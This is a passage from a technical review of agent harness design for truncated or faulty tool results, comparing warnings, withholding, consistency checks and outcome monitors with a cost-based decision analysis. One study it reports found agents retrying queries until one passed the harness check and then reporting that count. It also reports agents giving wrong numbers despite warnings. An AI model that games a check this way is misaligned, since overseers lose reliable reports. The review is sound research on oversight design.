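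The difference from the earlier studies may come from the instructions. Belcak and colleagues told the agent which files contained the text and gave it examples of how to read them selectively. The files were also the only source for the answer, so the agent couldn't use a second file as in the simulator test. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that naming the right file solved most of the problem, but no study has directly compared these explanations.

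Agents rarely reopen results they have already seen. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that removed old tool results from the prompt, saved them and gave agents a tool to retrieve them. In 36 of 64 combinations of model, task set and settings, no agent ever used the tool. Across 32 matched comparisons, agents with the tool did better in 15, worse in 14 and the same in three, and their average success rate was 0.36 points lower.

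That result is weak evidence about truncated output, because the agents in this test had received the results before the harness removed them and could already have noted what they needed. An agent that gets only a preview has much more to gain from opening the file. The low rate of use still suggests that an agent won't necessarily retrieve saved text just because it has a tool for doing so. Agents used the tool most when space was tightest, making 0.54 calls per task with a window of 32,000 tokens and 0.007 with 128,000.

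### When the source won't return the rest

Requesting more rows doesn't help if the source won't return them. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* gives the example of an agent looking for papers from the University of the Balearic Islands on improving data quality. The tool returned only 20 of the university's 66 researchers, and the agent never found the right paper.

Splitting the query may get around such a cap if the service supports a suitable filter. For example, the agent could request researchers one department at a time, if no department has more than 20. If no filter divides the list finely enough, the agent needs another source, such as a full download of the database.

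*Knowledge Graphs as Files* took that approach, giving agents the complete data as files and letting them write Python programs. On 710 test questions, the agent's top answer was correct 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for an agent with ready-made search tools and 74.2% for one that could also write programs using those tools. The caps therefore probably reduced accuracy only slightly on average, although they were decisive in the university example. Without Python, agents with the complete files scored only 68.3%, so full access helped only when the agent could process the data efficiently.

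Requesting more pages also can't recover an item that the search never matched. The list of files lacked the right one for 221 of Petrova and colleagues' 500 bug reports. In some cases, the file may have been beyond the limit of 50. In others, the bug report and the file's path had no words in common, so the agent would have needed a different search.

Output from a command can be harder to recover than a list. If the harness discarded the end of a test log, the agent can usually run the tests again, but an intermittent failure may not reappear. Rerunning a command can also repeat its side effects. If a script sends payment reminders and prints a line for each, rerunning it to see the missing lines would send every reminder again. In such cases the harness has to save the output the first time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that deleting a saved file breaks every earlier reference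 to it, so the harness should keep the file for as long as the agent might need it.

### When the data changes between requests

Pages fetched at different times may be inconsistent. For example, a deletion partway through a download can make the agent skip an invoice. If the total changes during the download, the safest response is to start again, but this may never succeed if the list changes every few seconds. A fixed cutoff date helps with new records, since an agent that asks for invoices issued up to June 30 won't receive one issued on July 1, however long the download takes. It doesn't protect against deletions, corrections or backdated invoices. For those, the agent needs a service that can export all the records as they stood at one moment.

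A saved copy avoids the problem because all its rows come from the same result, but it can become out of date. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a harness that archives old tool results and can return the original text on request. It doesn't run the tool again, so the text shows the source as it was at the first call. This is what the agent needs to find the lines missing from yesterday's test log, but if the user asks which invoices are unpaid now, the agent should query the billing service again, since customers may have paid some of them.

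## Warning the agent or withholding the result

If an agent can't get the missing rows, or doesn't try, the harness can leave the 50 invoices in the prompt with a completeness warning, or it can withhold the result so that the agent can't use it as an answer. A warning keeps the data available, but many models give a wrong answer despite it. Withholding the result prevents most wrong answers but leaves many questions unanswered.

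### What a warning can contain

A completeness warning can include up to five pieces of information:

- that data is missing;
- how much is missing;
- where the cut lies;
- how to get the rest;
- that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer.

A bare notice for the invoice file has only the first:

```
[Output truncated]
```

A full notice has all five:

```
PARTIAL RESULT: rows 1 to 50 of 120. The last 70 rows are missing.
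The file is in date order, so the newest invoices are missing.
To get the rest, call read_file with start_line=52.
These rows can't give a total, count or maximum for the whole file.
If you can't get the rest, "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer.
```

The full notice is about 80 tokens long and costs less than a tenth of a cent at the Claude Fable 5.2 price given earlier. Knowing where the result was cut helps the agent even if it never gets the other rows. For example, an agent that knows the newest invoices are missing can still add up the March ones.

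Developers' guides recommend most of these elements. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* advises developers who truncate results to include helpful instructions for the agent, such as to make several narrow searches instead of one broad search. Vercel's lesson recommends a notice that output was truncated and how much was removed, and a way to page through the rest where the tool supports it.

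ToolRegistry's header is closer to the full notice. When the library has saved the complete output, the header lists the original and shortened sizes, an identifier for the saved copy and the name of the tool that reads it. By default, a marker in the text also shows where it was cut. None of the three guides recommends telling the agent that it may leave a question unanswered, although this was the most effective addition to a warning in the experiments described below.

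### Notices about missing matches

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several notices on partial search results. Agents were asked to carry out irreversible requests, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two reservations matched the name. The right response was to ask the user which one to cancel. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. One column covers the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the other averages 36 earlier models.

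| What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One match, with no notice | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The vague note made no difference to the earlier models but stopped the newest ones from acting in most runs. It also stopped them when only one reservation matched and they should have gone ahead. With the same note added to that result, they acted in fewer than 15% of runs. A count avoids this problem because it distinguishes one match from several. When the count was two, the newest models always opened the second reservation before deciding what to do.

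Many tools give no notice that a result may be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. About two in five of the connectors and toolkits that limit their results gave no sign that more records might exist.

### Where the warning appears

The position of a message can matter as much as its wording. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied failed tool calls in open models. When the error was temporary, the right response was to repeat the call, but five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases when the error appeared only in the tool result. With the failed call removed and the error restated in the user's message, those five almost always repeated the call.

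The same change caused a different problem in Llama 3.1 8B, which kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again" didn't stop it in any of 60 cases, but a new user message placed after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60. These tests suggest that a warning at the end of a long list might work better as a separate message, but no position was best for every model, and nobody has tested this on truncated results.

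### Warning and withholding compared

Dip and colleagues compared warning and withholding most directly. Seven open models had to find how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the service returned a plausible count with no error message, and repeating the query gave the same number. The harness tested each count with the consistency check described earlier, which requires, for example, that paid and unpaid invoices add up to all invoices. The researchers varied what the harness did when a count failed this check.

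| Harness response | Wrong | Correct | Unanswered | Correct when the service worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (and no check) | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning that names recovery tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% | 82.5% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Rejects unchecked counts but leaves them visible | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
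| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The plain warning failed even though agents noticed it. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default, even when they have evidence against it.

Permission to abstain was a short addition to the agent's instructions that let it answer that the count could not be determined. Without the check, 73.3% of answers were wrong even with this instruction, so agents needed both a reason to doubt the number and an acceptable alternative to reporting it. The required status line discussed earlier seems to have worked for a similar reason. But with both a warning and permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, while withholding the result kept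 it below 4% for all seven models.

Withholding works in four steps:

1. The harness repeats a query whose count failed the check.
2. If the new count also fails, the harness removes the number from the response. A note tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
3. If the agent answers with a count that hasn't passed the check, the harness rejects the answer.
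4. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

The note in step 2 also allows the agent to abstain, so the effect of enforcement is closer to the difference between 18.2% and 1.7% than to the difference between 70.1% and 1.7%.

Withholding the number also helped. When the harness showed the number and only rejected unchecked answers, agents often tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count. This pattern accounted for 130 of the 266 wrong answers under that rule. When the harness withheld the number, the same pattern produced 13 wrong answers.

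Withholding tool results works well only with a good detector. When the harness blocked every result that a judge model flagged as suspicious, without giving the judge the output of the consistency check, 70.8% of answers were still wrong.

### Results with stronger models

Dip and colleagues also tested three GPT-5.6 models. The first three numeric columns give the share of wrong answers when the service was faulty.

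| Harness response | Sol | Terra | Luna | Average correct when the service worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Withholds the count | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers with no guard, but a warning worked well for it. Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one. All three models come from the same family, so a developer can't assume that a warning that works for one model will work for a related one.

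Both forms of warning also reduced accuracy when the service worked, and Dip and colleagues don't explain why. These models still gave wrong answers 31.5–36.1% of the time when the failed number stayed visible and unchecked answers were rejected, so removing the number mattered even more for them than for the open models.

### What withholding costs

Withholding prevented wrong answers mainly by leaving questions unanswered. When the service was faulty, agents left 95.8% of questions unanswered with withholding and answered 2.4% correctly, compared with 16.4% answered correctly without a guard. Many of the correct answers were probably lost when the service ignored the word "not", because that fault sets off the check even when the agent's count is right.

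Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *λ* and an unanswered question is worth 0. If *c* is the share of correct answers and *w* the share of wrong ones, the average value of a run is *c* − *λw*. Withholding is better than no guard when *λ* exceeds

*λ*\* = (*c*<sub>none</sub> − *c*<sub>withhold</sub>) / (*w*<sub>none</sub> − *w*<sub>withhold</sub>) = (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.2

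So withholding the result is better if a wrong count does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong invoice total would easily do that much harm. The calculation covers only runs with a fault, but withholding didn't change average accuracy when the service worked.

In practice, an agent uses a mixture of working and faulty services. Dip and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of runs had a fault, an agent with no guard would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. Withholding would lower those figures to 67% and 3.3%.

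Withholding a result leaves far fewer questions unanswered when the agent has a way to correct its request. In a test on nine public APIs, agents received documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, and the APIs ignored the misnamed filter. Without any check on the requests, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. When the harness checked each request against the API's published parameters and blocked those with misnamed filters, wrong answers fell to 21.3% and correct answers rose to 69.5%. This is most likely because the harness also returned the list of valid names, so the agent could find the right one on many of the APIs.

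A harness can also try to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the faults this method was designed for, agents gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in only 3.0%. On six new types of fault, the method returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user would have no reason to doubt them.

### Wrong counts are not truncated lists

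Most of the faults in these experiments changed a count, usually by ignoring or misreading a condition, and none cut a text short. The fault closest to truncation was a service that never reported more than five matches. With no guard, 92.9% of answers were wrong on this fault. A warning cut this to 83.9%, a warning with permission to abstain to 23.6%, and withholding the result to 2.0%. The main result also holds for capped totals.

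A truncated invoice list still contains 50 correct rows, which an agent can use to answer some questions, whereas a wrong count has no such use. Dip and colleagues' tests with lists of records suggest that withholding is harder to justify for lists. On fault types that they added after designing the method, withholding cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. By the formula above, *λ*\* is about 1.9, so a wrong list would have to do nearly twice as much harm as a correct one does good for withholding to be worthwhile.

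### Outcome Monitors

Warnings worked much better in another study. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a detector that learns what normal results look like and warns the agent when a result breaks the pattern. It learns rules, called outcome contracts, from runs in which every tool worked. For an invoice tool, the contracts might include:

- every invoice has an amount, and the amount is a number;
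- the amount is positive;
- the customer number in the result matches the one in the request;
- the currency is one that appeared in earlier results.

The detector accepts a rule only if it held in every clean example and there were enough examples. For example, a rule that a value is always positive needs at least three. From 400 clean runs, the detector learned 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a model. Tests on each task used only rules learned from other tasks.

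When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a warning, which the agent can ignore. The warning names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover, including substitutes for the failed tool.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 faulty tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step jobs such as looking up prices and making bookings. The monitor raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). It turned 62 failures into successes and seven successes into failures. After 48.6% of the warnings, the agent next called one of the listed substitutes.

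Another test was run to find out which part of the warning helped. Two DeepSeek models each worked on 57 tasks under three conditions. In the second and third conditions, every tool result carried the same general warning.

| Condition | Completed runs, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 |
| Warning without the list of recovery tools | 30 |
| Warning with the list | 43 |

Without the list, the gain disappeared. The list showed which tools could replace which, and the agent couldn't learn this from the tools' own descriptions. The gain from the list was 11.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 20.2, so its size is uncertain. In a separate comparison, naming the broken rule was no better than a general caution, though that test could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points.

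The detector would probably not catch the truncated invoice file. Each of the 50 rows has a positive amount and a valid date, so none breaks a rule. In a test with faults modeled on real incidents, the monitor caught none of the eight truncated results with either model. Its results are therefore evidence about what to write in a warning, but not about how to detect missing rows.

### What the agent could do next

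The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The table compares the agents' situations.

| | Panthi and Abdelfattah | Dip and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a warning, the agent could | Often switch to another tool | Mostly query the same faulty service again |
| Success meant | Completing the task | Avoiding a wrong number |
| Effect of the warning | Completed runs rose from 10.9% to 28.1% | Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 70.1% |

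Dip and colleagues also tested a warning that named recovery tools. It cut wrong answers to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 14.1% with the plain warning to 9.8%. Naming the tools led agents to give up more often.

The choice of measure also matters. If Dip and colleagues had measured only correct answers, withholding would look like a failure, because it reduced them from 16.4% to 2.4%. With Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor, 230 of the 320 runs still failed, and their completion rate doesn't show how many of those agents admitted failure and how many gave a wrong answer.

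Dip and colleagues tested the monitor's warnings in both settings with the same seven models, and their results support this explanation. On the count questions, 72.2% of answers were still wrong with the warnings, partly because the learned rules flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs. On ToolMaze, adding the warnings to a checklist raised task success under silent faults from 23.2% to 32.7%.

A warning about the invoice file could fall into either group. If the file reader can return the other 70 rows, a notice with the starting line lets the agent complete the task. This fits Kumar and Pandey's finding that agents narrowed their search more often when a truncation notice included advice. If no more rows are available, the notice needs to make clear that the agent may leave the total undetermined.

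### The case against withholding

The main objection to withholding is that detectors make mistakes. When a detector raises a false alarm, withholding removes good data, while a warning adds some text that the agent can ignore. In the tests described earlier, withholding would have blocked the 43 correct counts that set off Dip and colleagues' consistency check. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a harness that blocks actions conflicting with its own record of the task. When the record is wrong, the harness blocks correct actions.

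Dip and colleagues' harness withholds a result on the basis of a learned rule only if the rule's estimated false alarm rate is at most 1%, and otherwise adds a warning. They estimate this rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of clean examples in which the rule held, so withholding requires at least 98 examples. No learned rule in their ToolMaze tests had more than 52, so the harness only added warnings there. Tasks succeeded slightly less often with an earlier version that withheld results on the basis of learned rules (32.1%) than with warnings (33.5%).

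Warnings can also do harm. When Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their monitor on 114 runs without faults, it gave false warnings in 14 of them. Five runs failed that would otherwise have succeeded, and five succeeded that would otherwise have failed.

When the harness truncates a result itself, it can't raise a false alarm about the cut, because it has an exact record of what it removed. But withholding the result may discard rows that were enough to answer the question. For example, if the user asks whether any invoice is unpaid and four of the remaining rows show unpaid invoices, the agent could have answered from the truncated list.

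One reply is to withhold only part of the result. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the harness removed only the failed count and left the rest of the response. With the invoice file, a harness could show the 50 rows but reject any total based on them. It would have to identify which answers depend on the missing rows. None of these studies tested such a rule on truncated lists.

Agents also don't always benefit from partial data. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues described earlier, agents did better when a tool reported that the data was unavailable than when it returned part of it. Those agents could find the answer elsewhere, so the result might reverse if the partial data were the only source.

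A tool can also withhold a result until the agent supplies more information. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to tasks from a retail benchmark. The original lookup returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. They then built a lookup that returned no account until the agent supplied a matching street address. Agents asked the user for the street and completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as when only one customer had that name (66.0%). The simulated user always knew the address and gave it truthfully, so agents might complete fewer tasks with real users.

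## Choosing between fetching, warning, withholding and answering

An agent can choose how to respond to a possibly partial result by comparing the expected loss of each response, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a user asks for the invoice total, and the file tool returns exactly 50 rows with no truncation marker. The comparison needs six numbers, and the table gives illustrative values for them.

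| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that an answer from these rows is wrong | 0.4 |
| *L* | Loss from a wrong answer | $100 |
| *c* | Cost of fetching the rest | $2 |
| *q* | Chance that the answer is wrong after fetching | 0.05 |
| *A* | Cost of giving no answer | $15 |
| *h* | Chance that the agent heeds a warning and declines to answer | 0.1 |

The $2 mostly covers the user's waiting time, since the tokens cost only cents. The $15 covers the time someone needs to look up the total by hand. *q* is above zero because the agent can still make mistakes with complete data.

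Suppose the user instead asks whether any invoice is unpaid, and row 12 shows an unpaid one. The agent could still misread the row, so *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.01.

| Response | Expected cost | Invoice total | Any unpaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the 50 rows | *pL* | $40 | $2 |
| Fetch the rest, then answer | *c* + *qL* | $7 | $3 |
| Withhold the result | *A* | $15 | $15 |
| Warn the agent | *hA* + (1 − *h*)*pL* | $37.50 | $3.30 |

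Fetching has the lowest expected loss for the total, and answering immediately has the lowest for the unpaid invoice. The expected loss from warning is only slightly lower than from answering because nine agents in ten ignore the warning. If the result included the line "50 of 120 rows shown", *p* would rise to nearly 1 for the total but stay at 0.02 for the unpaid invoice.

### The value of information

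Fetching is worthwhile if the reduction in expected loss outweighs the time and compute it uses. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information, an idea that Ronald Howard helped to develop in the 1960s. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies it to people, such as patent examiners, who must decide whether to read another document.

For the invoice total, fetching lowers the expected loss from a wrong answer by $35, from $40 to $5. But a harness that couldn't fetch the rest would withhold the result at a cost of $15, so the missing rows are worth only $10:

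value of fetching = min(*pL*, *A*) − *qL* = 15 − 5 = $10

That is still more than the $2 cost. For the unpaid invoice, the value is only $1 (2 − 1), so fetching isn't worthwhile.

This calculation can go wrong if the harness calculates the value of fetching one page at a time. Suppose the other 70 invoices are on two pages. After fetching the next page, the agent has 100 of 120 invoices and its total is still wrong, so fetching that page appears to have no value. The harness has to calculate the value of fetching both pages together. A patent examiner has less of this problem because a single document can be useful by itself.

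An agent can also get information by asking the user, but this takes the user's attention. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to decide when an agent should ask for clarification. They tested their method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives, with the largest gains when questions were burdensome.

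### The option to give no answer

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the system should abstain when the expected loss from a prediction exceeds the loss from rejecting the case. In the invoice example, the agent should withhold when *pL* > *A*, that is, when *p* is above *A*/*L* = 15%.

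If the agent can't fetch the rest, the harness should therefore withhold the total but let the agent answer the question about unpaid invoices.

The agent could also give a weaker answer. If no amounts are negative, "at least $21,000" is almost certainly right. If lacking the exact total costs the user only $5, this answer is cheaper than fetching ($7) or withholding ($15).

### When a warning is worthwhile

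In the basic formula, a warning never has a lower loss than both withholding and answering, because its loss is a weighted average of theirs. To improve on both, a warning has to do more than make some agents decline at random.

It could lead agents to fetch the missing rows. If a share *f* of them do, the expected cost becomes:

*f*(*c* + *qL*) + *hA* + (1 − *f* − *h*)*pL*

With *f* = 0.7, this gives $14.40 for the invoice total, slightly less than withholding. The two cost the same when *f* is about 0.68. In Kumar and Pandey's data, 76.9% of agents' next actions after a notice with advice were narrower queries, but not all of those would have recovered the missing data. If the harness can fetch the rows itself, that costs only $7.

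A warning can also help if agents decline mainly when they would otherwise be wrong. If they decline in 90% of those cases and in only 10% of the cases where they would be right, the expected cost falls to $10.30, compared with $29.50 if the same number of agents declined at random.

### Irreversible actions

The order changes when a mistake would be hard to undo. Suppose the agent will use the total to make an irreversible payment, and a wrong payment would cost $10,000.

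| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay on the basis of the 50 rows | $4,000 |
| Fetch the rest, then pay | $502 |
| Withhold the result and ask a person | $15 |
| Warn the agent | $3,601.50 |

Fetching was the best response when the agent only had to report the total, but a 5% chance of error is now too high. The agent could fetch the rows and pay without asking only if *q* were below 0.13%. Fetching them may still be worthwhile for the person who checks the payment.

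Fetching can be irreversible if it repeats an action. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second response. In tasks such as making bookings, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. Their own harness, which repeated only calls whose results failed a check, did so 0.24 times. For calls with such side effects, *c* must include the harm of repeating the action.

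### When to stop searching

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) examines a similar choice, between searching again and answering, in Search-R1, an agent trained to search several times before answering. Before each new search, Luo had a model answer from the text found so far, without showing that answer to the agent. Across 200 questions, 143 of the agent's 523 searches (27.3%) began when the model's answer was already right. For 60 questions, the extra searches were unnecessary but did no other harm. For another ten, an earlier answer from the model was right but the agent's final answer was wrong.

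Unnecessary searches are much harder to identify without knowing the right answer. Luo trained a small model to judge when the agent had enough evidence and tested it on 800 other questions. It saved 77 of 2,081 searches (3.7%), but the agent gave five fewer correct answers overall. Stopping early was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer cost less than about 15 searches. At the invoice example's prices, stopping early would save $154 on searches and lose $500 through wrong answers, before counting the cost of running the judge. The loss of accuracy is uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1.25 percentage points.

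*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a model can make this trade-off itself. In one game, a prize was in one of three boxes. The model could check a box before choosing, but each check reduced the value of the prize. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and in 23% when it didn't. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the best strategy depends on the probabilities. But the model also needed to reason about them. When the prompt gave the probabilities but thinking mode was off, the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of games.

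For factual questions, Ding and colleagues' rule is to search when *γ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1 − *p*, where *γ* is the fraction of a correct answer's value that remains after a search. Here they had to estimate the model's chance of being right. Giving the model this estimate raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293, a much smaller gain than in the game.

In another experiment, agents had to work out the format of a data file, and could either test their assumptions first or run their code immediately. Even after training that rewarded low costs, agents without stated probabilities always tested first, including when running the code was cheaper.

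### When the probabilities are unknown

A harness rarely has access to *p*, and a model's stated confidence can be a poor substitute. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on very difficult exam questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points across the models.

Errors of this size can reverse the choice. If a model's stated confidence in the invoice total is 95% but its real chance of being right is 60%, the expected cost of answering appears to be $5 instead of $40. An agent following the rule would then answer instead of paying $7 to fetch the rest.

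Past results can help correct the estimate. Ding and colleagues adjusted a model's stated confidence to match its record on similar questions, which reduced the average error from 62 points to 3. But a correction or threshold may not work on new data. Luo chose a threshold at which 91% of the judge's decisions to stop were right, based on only 11 decisions. On the test questions, 62% were right.

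*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A harness could use different thresholds for totals and single values, since a truncated list affects them differently.

The harness often doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. With the other invoice figures unchanged, fetching is the best choice whenever *p* is above 7%, so it is right at both 40% and 80%. The harness only has to identify the cases where the visible rows are almost certainly enough.

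The error rate after recovery, *q*, can be equally hard to estimate. When Dip and colleagues' harness recalculated faulty counts of the kinds it was designed for, withholding was better only if a wrong answer did more than about 44 times as much harm as a correct one did good. For new types of fault, this break-even ratio fell to 0.8. A developer who knew only the first result would recalculate too often.

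### When more text makes answers worse

The rule favors fetching when it lowers the chance of error enough to justify it, but sometimes fetching raises that chance (*q* is higher than *p*). In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", had no valid answer.

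| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |

o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. As the model was allowed more searches, it declined fewer unanswerable questions, and the cost per correct response kept rising.

Fetching more rows from the invoice file helps an agent work out the total but not the company's profit, because the file doesn't list costs. The extra rows might even make the agent more willing to guess. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when search results included evidence that a question had no answer. A note that the file contains no cost data might therefore help more than another page of invoices, though they did not test such notes.

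### Who should make the choice

The model can judge what the question requires, while the harness can record what it cut and enforce a rule. Several studies suggest that models use information about costs poorly.

Wang and colleagues told models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost *λ* points and declining to answer scored zero. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models hardly changed how often they answered as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

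The researchers then applied the rule outside the model, using its stated confidence. On the difficult exam questions, this improved all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 or more. It corrected the models' decisions but not their overconfidence, and every average score was still below zero. Declining every question would have scored higher.

Models may respond more to the reward for declining to answer than to the penalty for being wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) first tested GPT-5 mini with one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for declining. Of the answers the model gave, 41.8% were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left this rate almost unchanged at 42.5%, while raising the reward for declining to 40 cut it to 28.5%. This fits Dip and colleagues' finding that a warning works much better when the agent is allowed not to answer.

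Dip and colleagues also compared the two arrangements using the same judge model and the same evidence from the consistency check. Under faults, 71.2% of answers were wrong when the judge's verdict was only advice to the agent, compared with 6.1% when the harness enforced the verdict by blocking suspect results. Blocking also lowered the share of correct answers, from 17.4% to 3.5% under faults and from 86.5% to 81.7% when the service worked.

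A fixed rule can also be too crude, since the same 50 rows may answer one question and not another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent that chose how many of the top search results to read did worse than one given the best fixed number. When the agent could see the previews described earlier, it did better than with the fixed numbers tested. This suggests that a model chooses better when it has some evidence of what it would gain by reading more.

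Designers can also divide the decision between a model and an outside program:

- Joren and colleagues used a small separate model to decide when the main model should answer, and the designer could adjust how cautious it was. Training the main model itself was less successful. With Mistral 3, it could increase abstention but reduced the number of correct answers.
- *CaRT* (2025) leaves the decision to the model but trains it to recognize when it has enough information to stop.
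- *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) lets the agent decide by default. A controller stops the search after several unhelpful results in a row, or tells the agent to continue if recent results were useful and it is not yet confident in the correct answer. The second test requires the correct answer, so it works in training but not with a real user's question.

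For truncated results, the harness could fetch the rest automatically when doing so takes few resources and has no side effects. Kaynar and colleagues' agents rarely repeated a call that had returned partial data, so an agent given the choice might not try. If the rest is unavailable, the model could classify whether the question needs every row or can be answered from the visible ones. The harness would then reject an exact total but allow an answer such as "yes, invoice 12 is unpaid". For an irreversible payment, it would require a complete result or a person's approval, whatever the model's confidence. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it would fail if the model misclassified the question.
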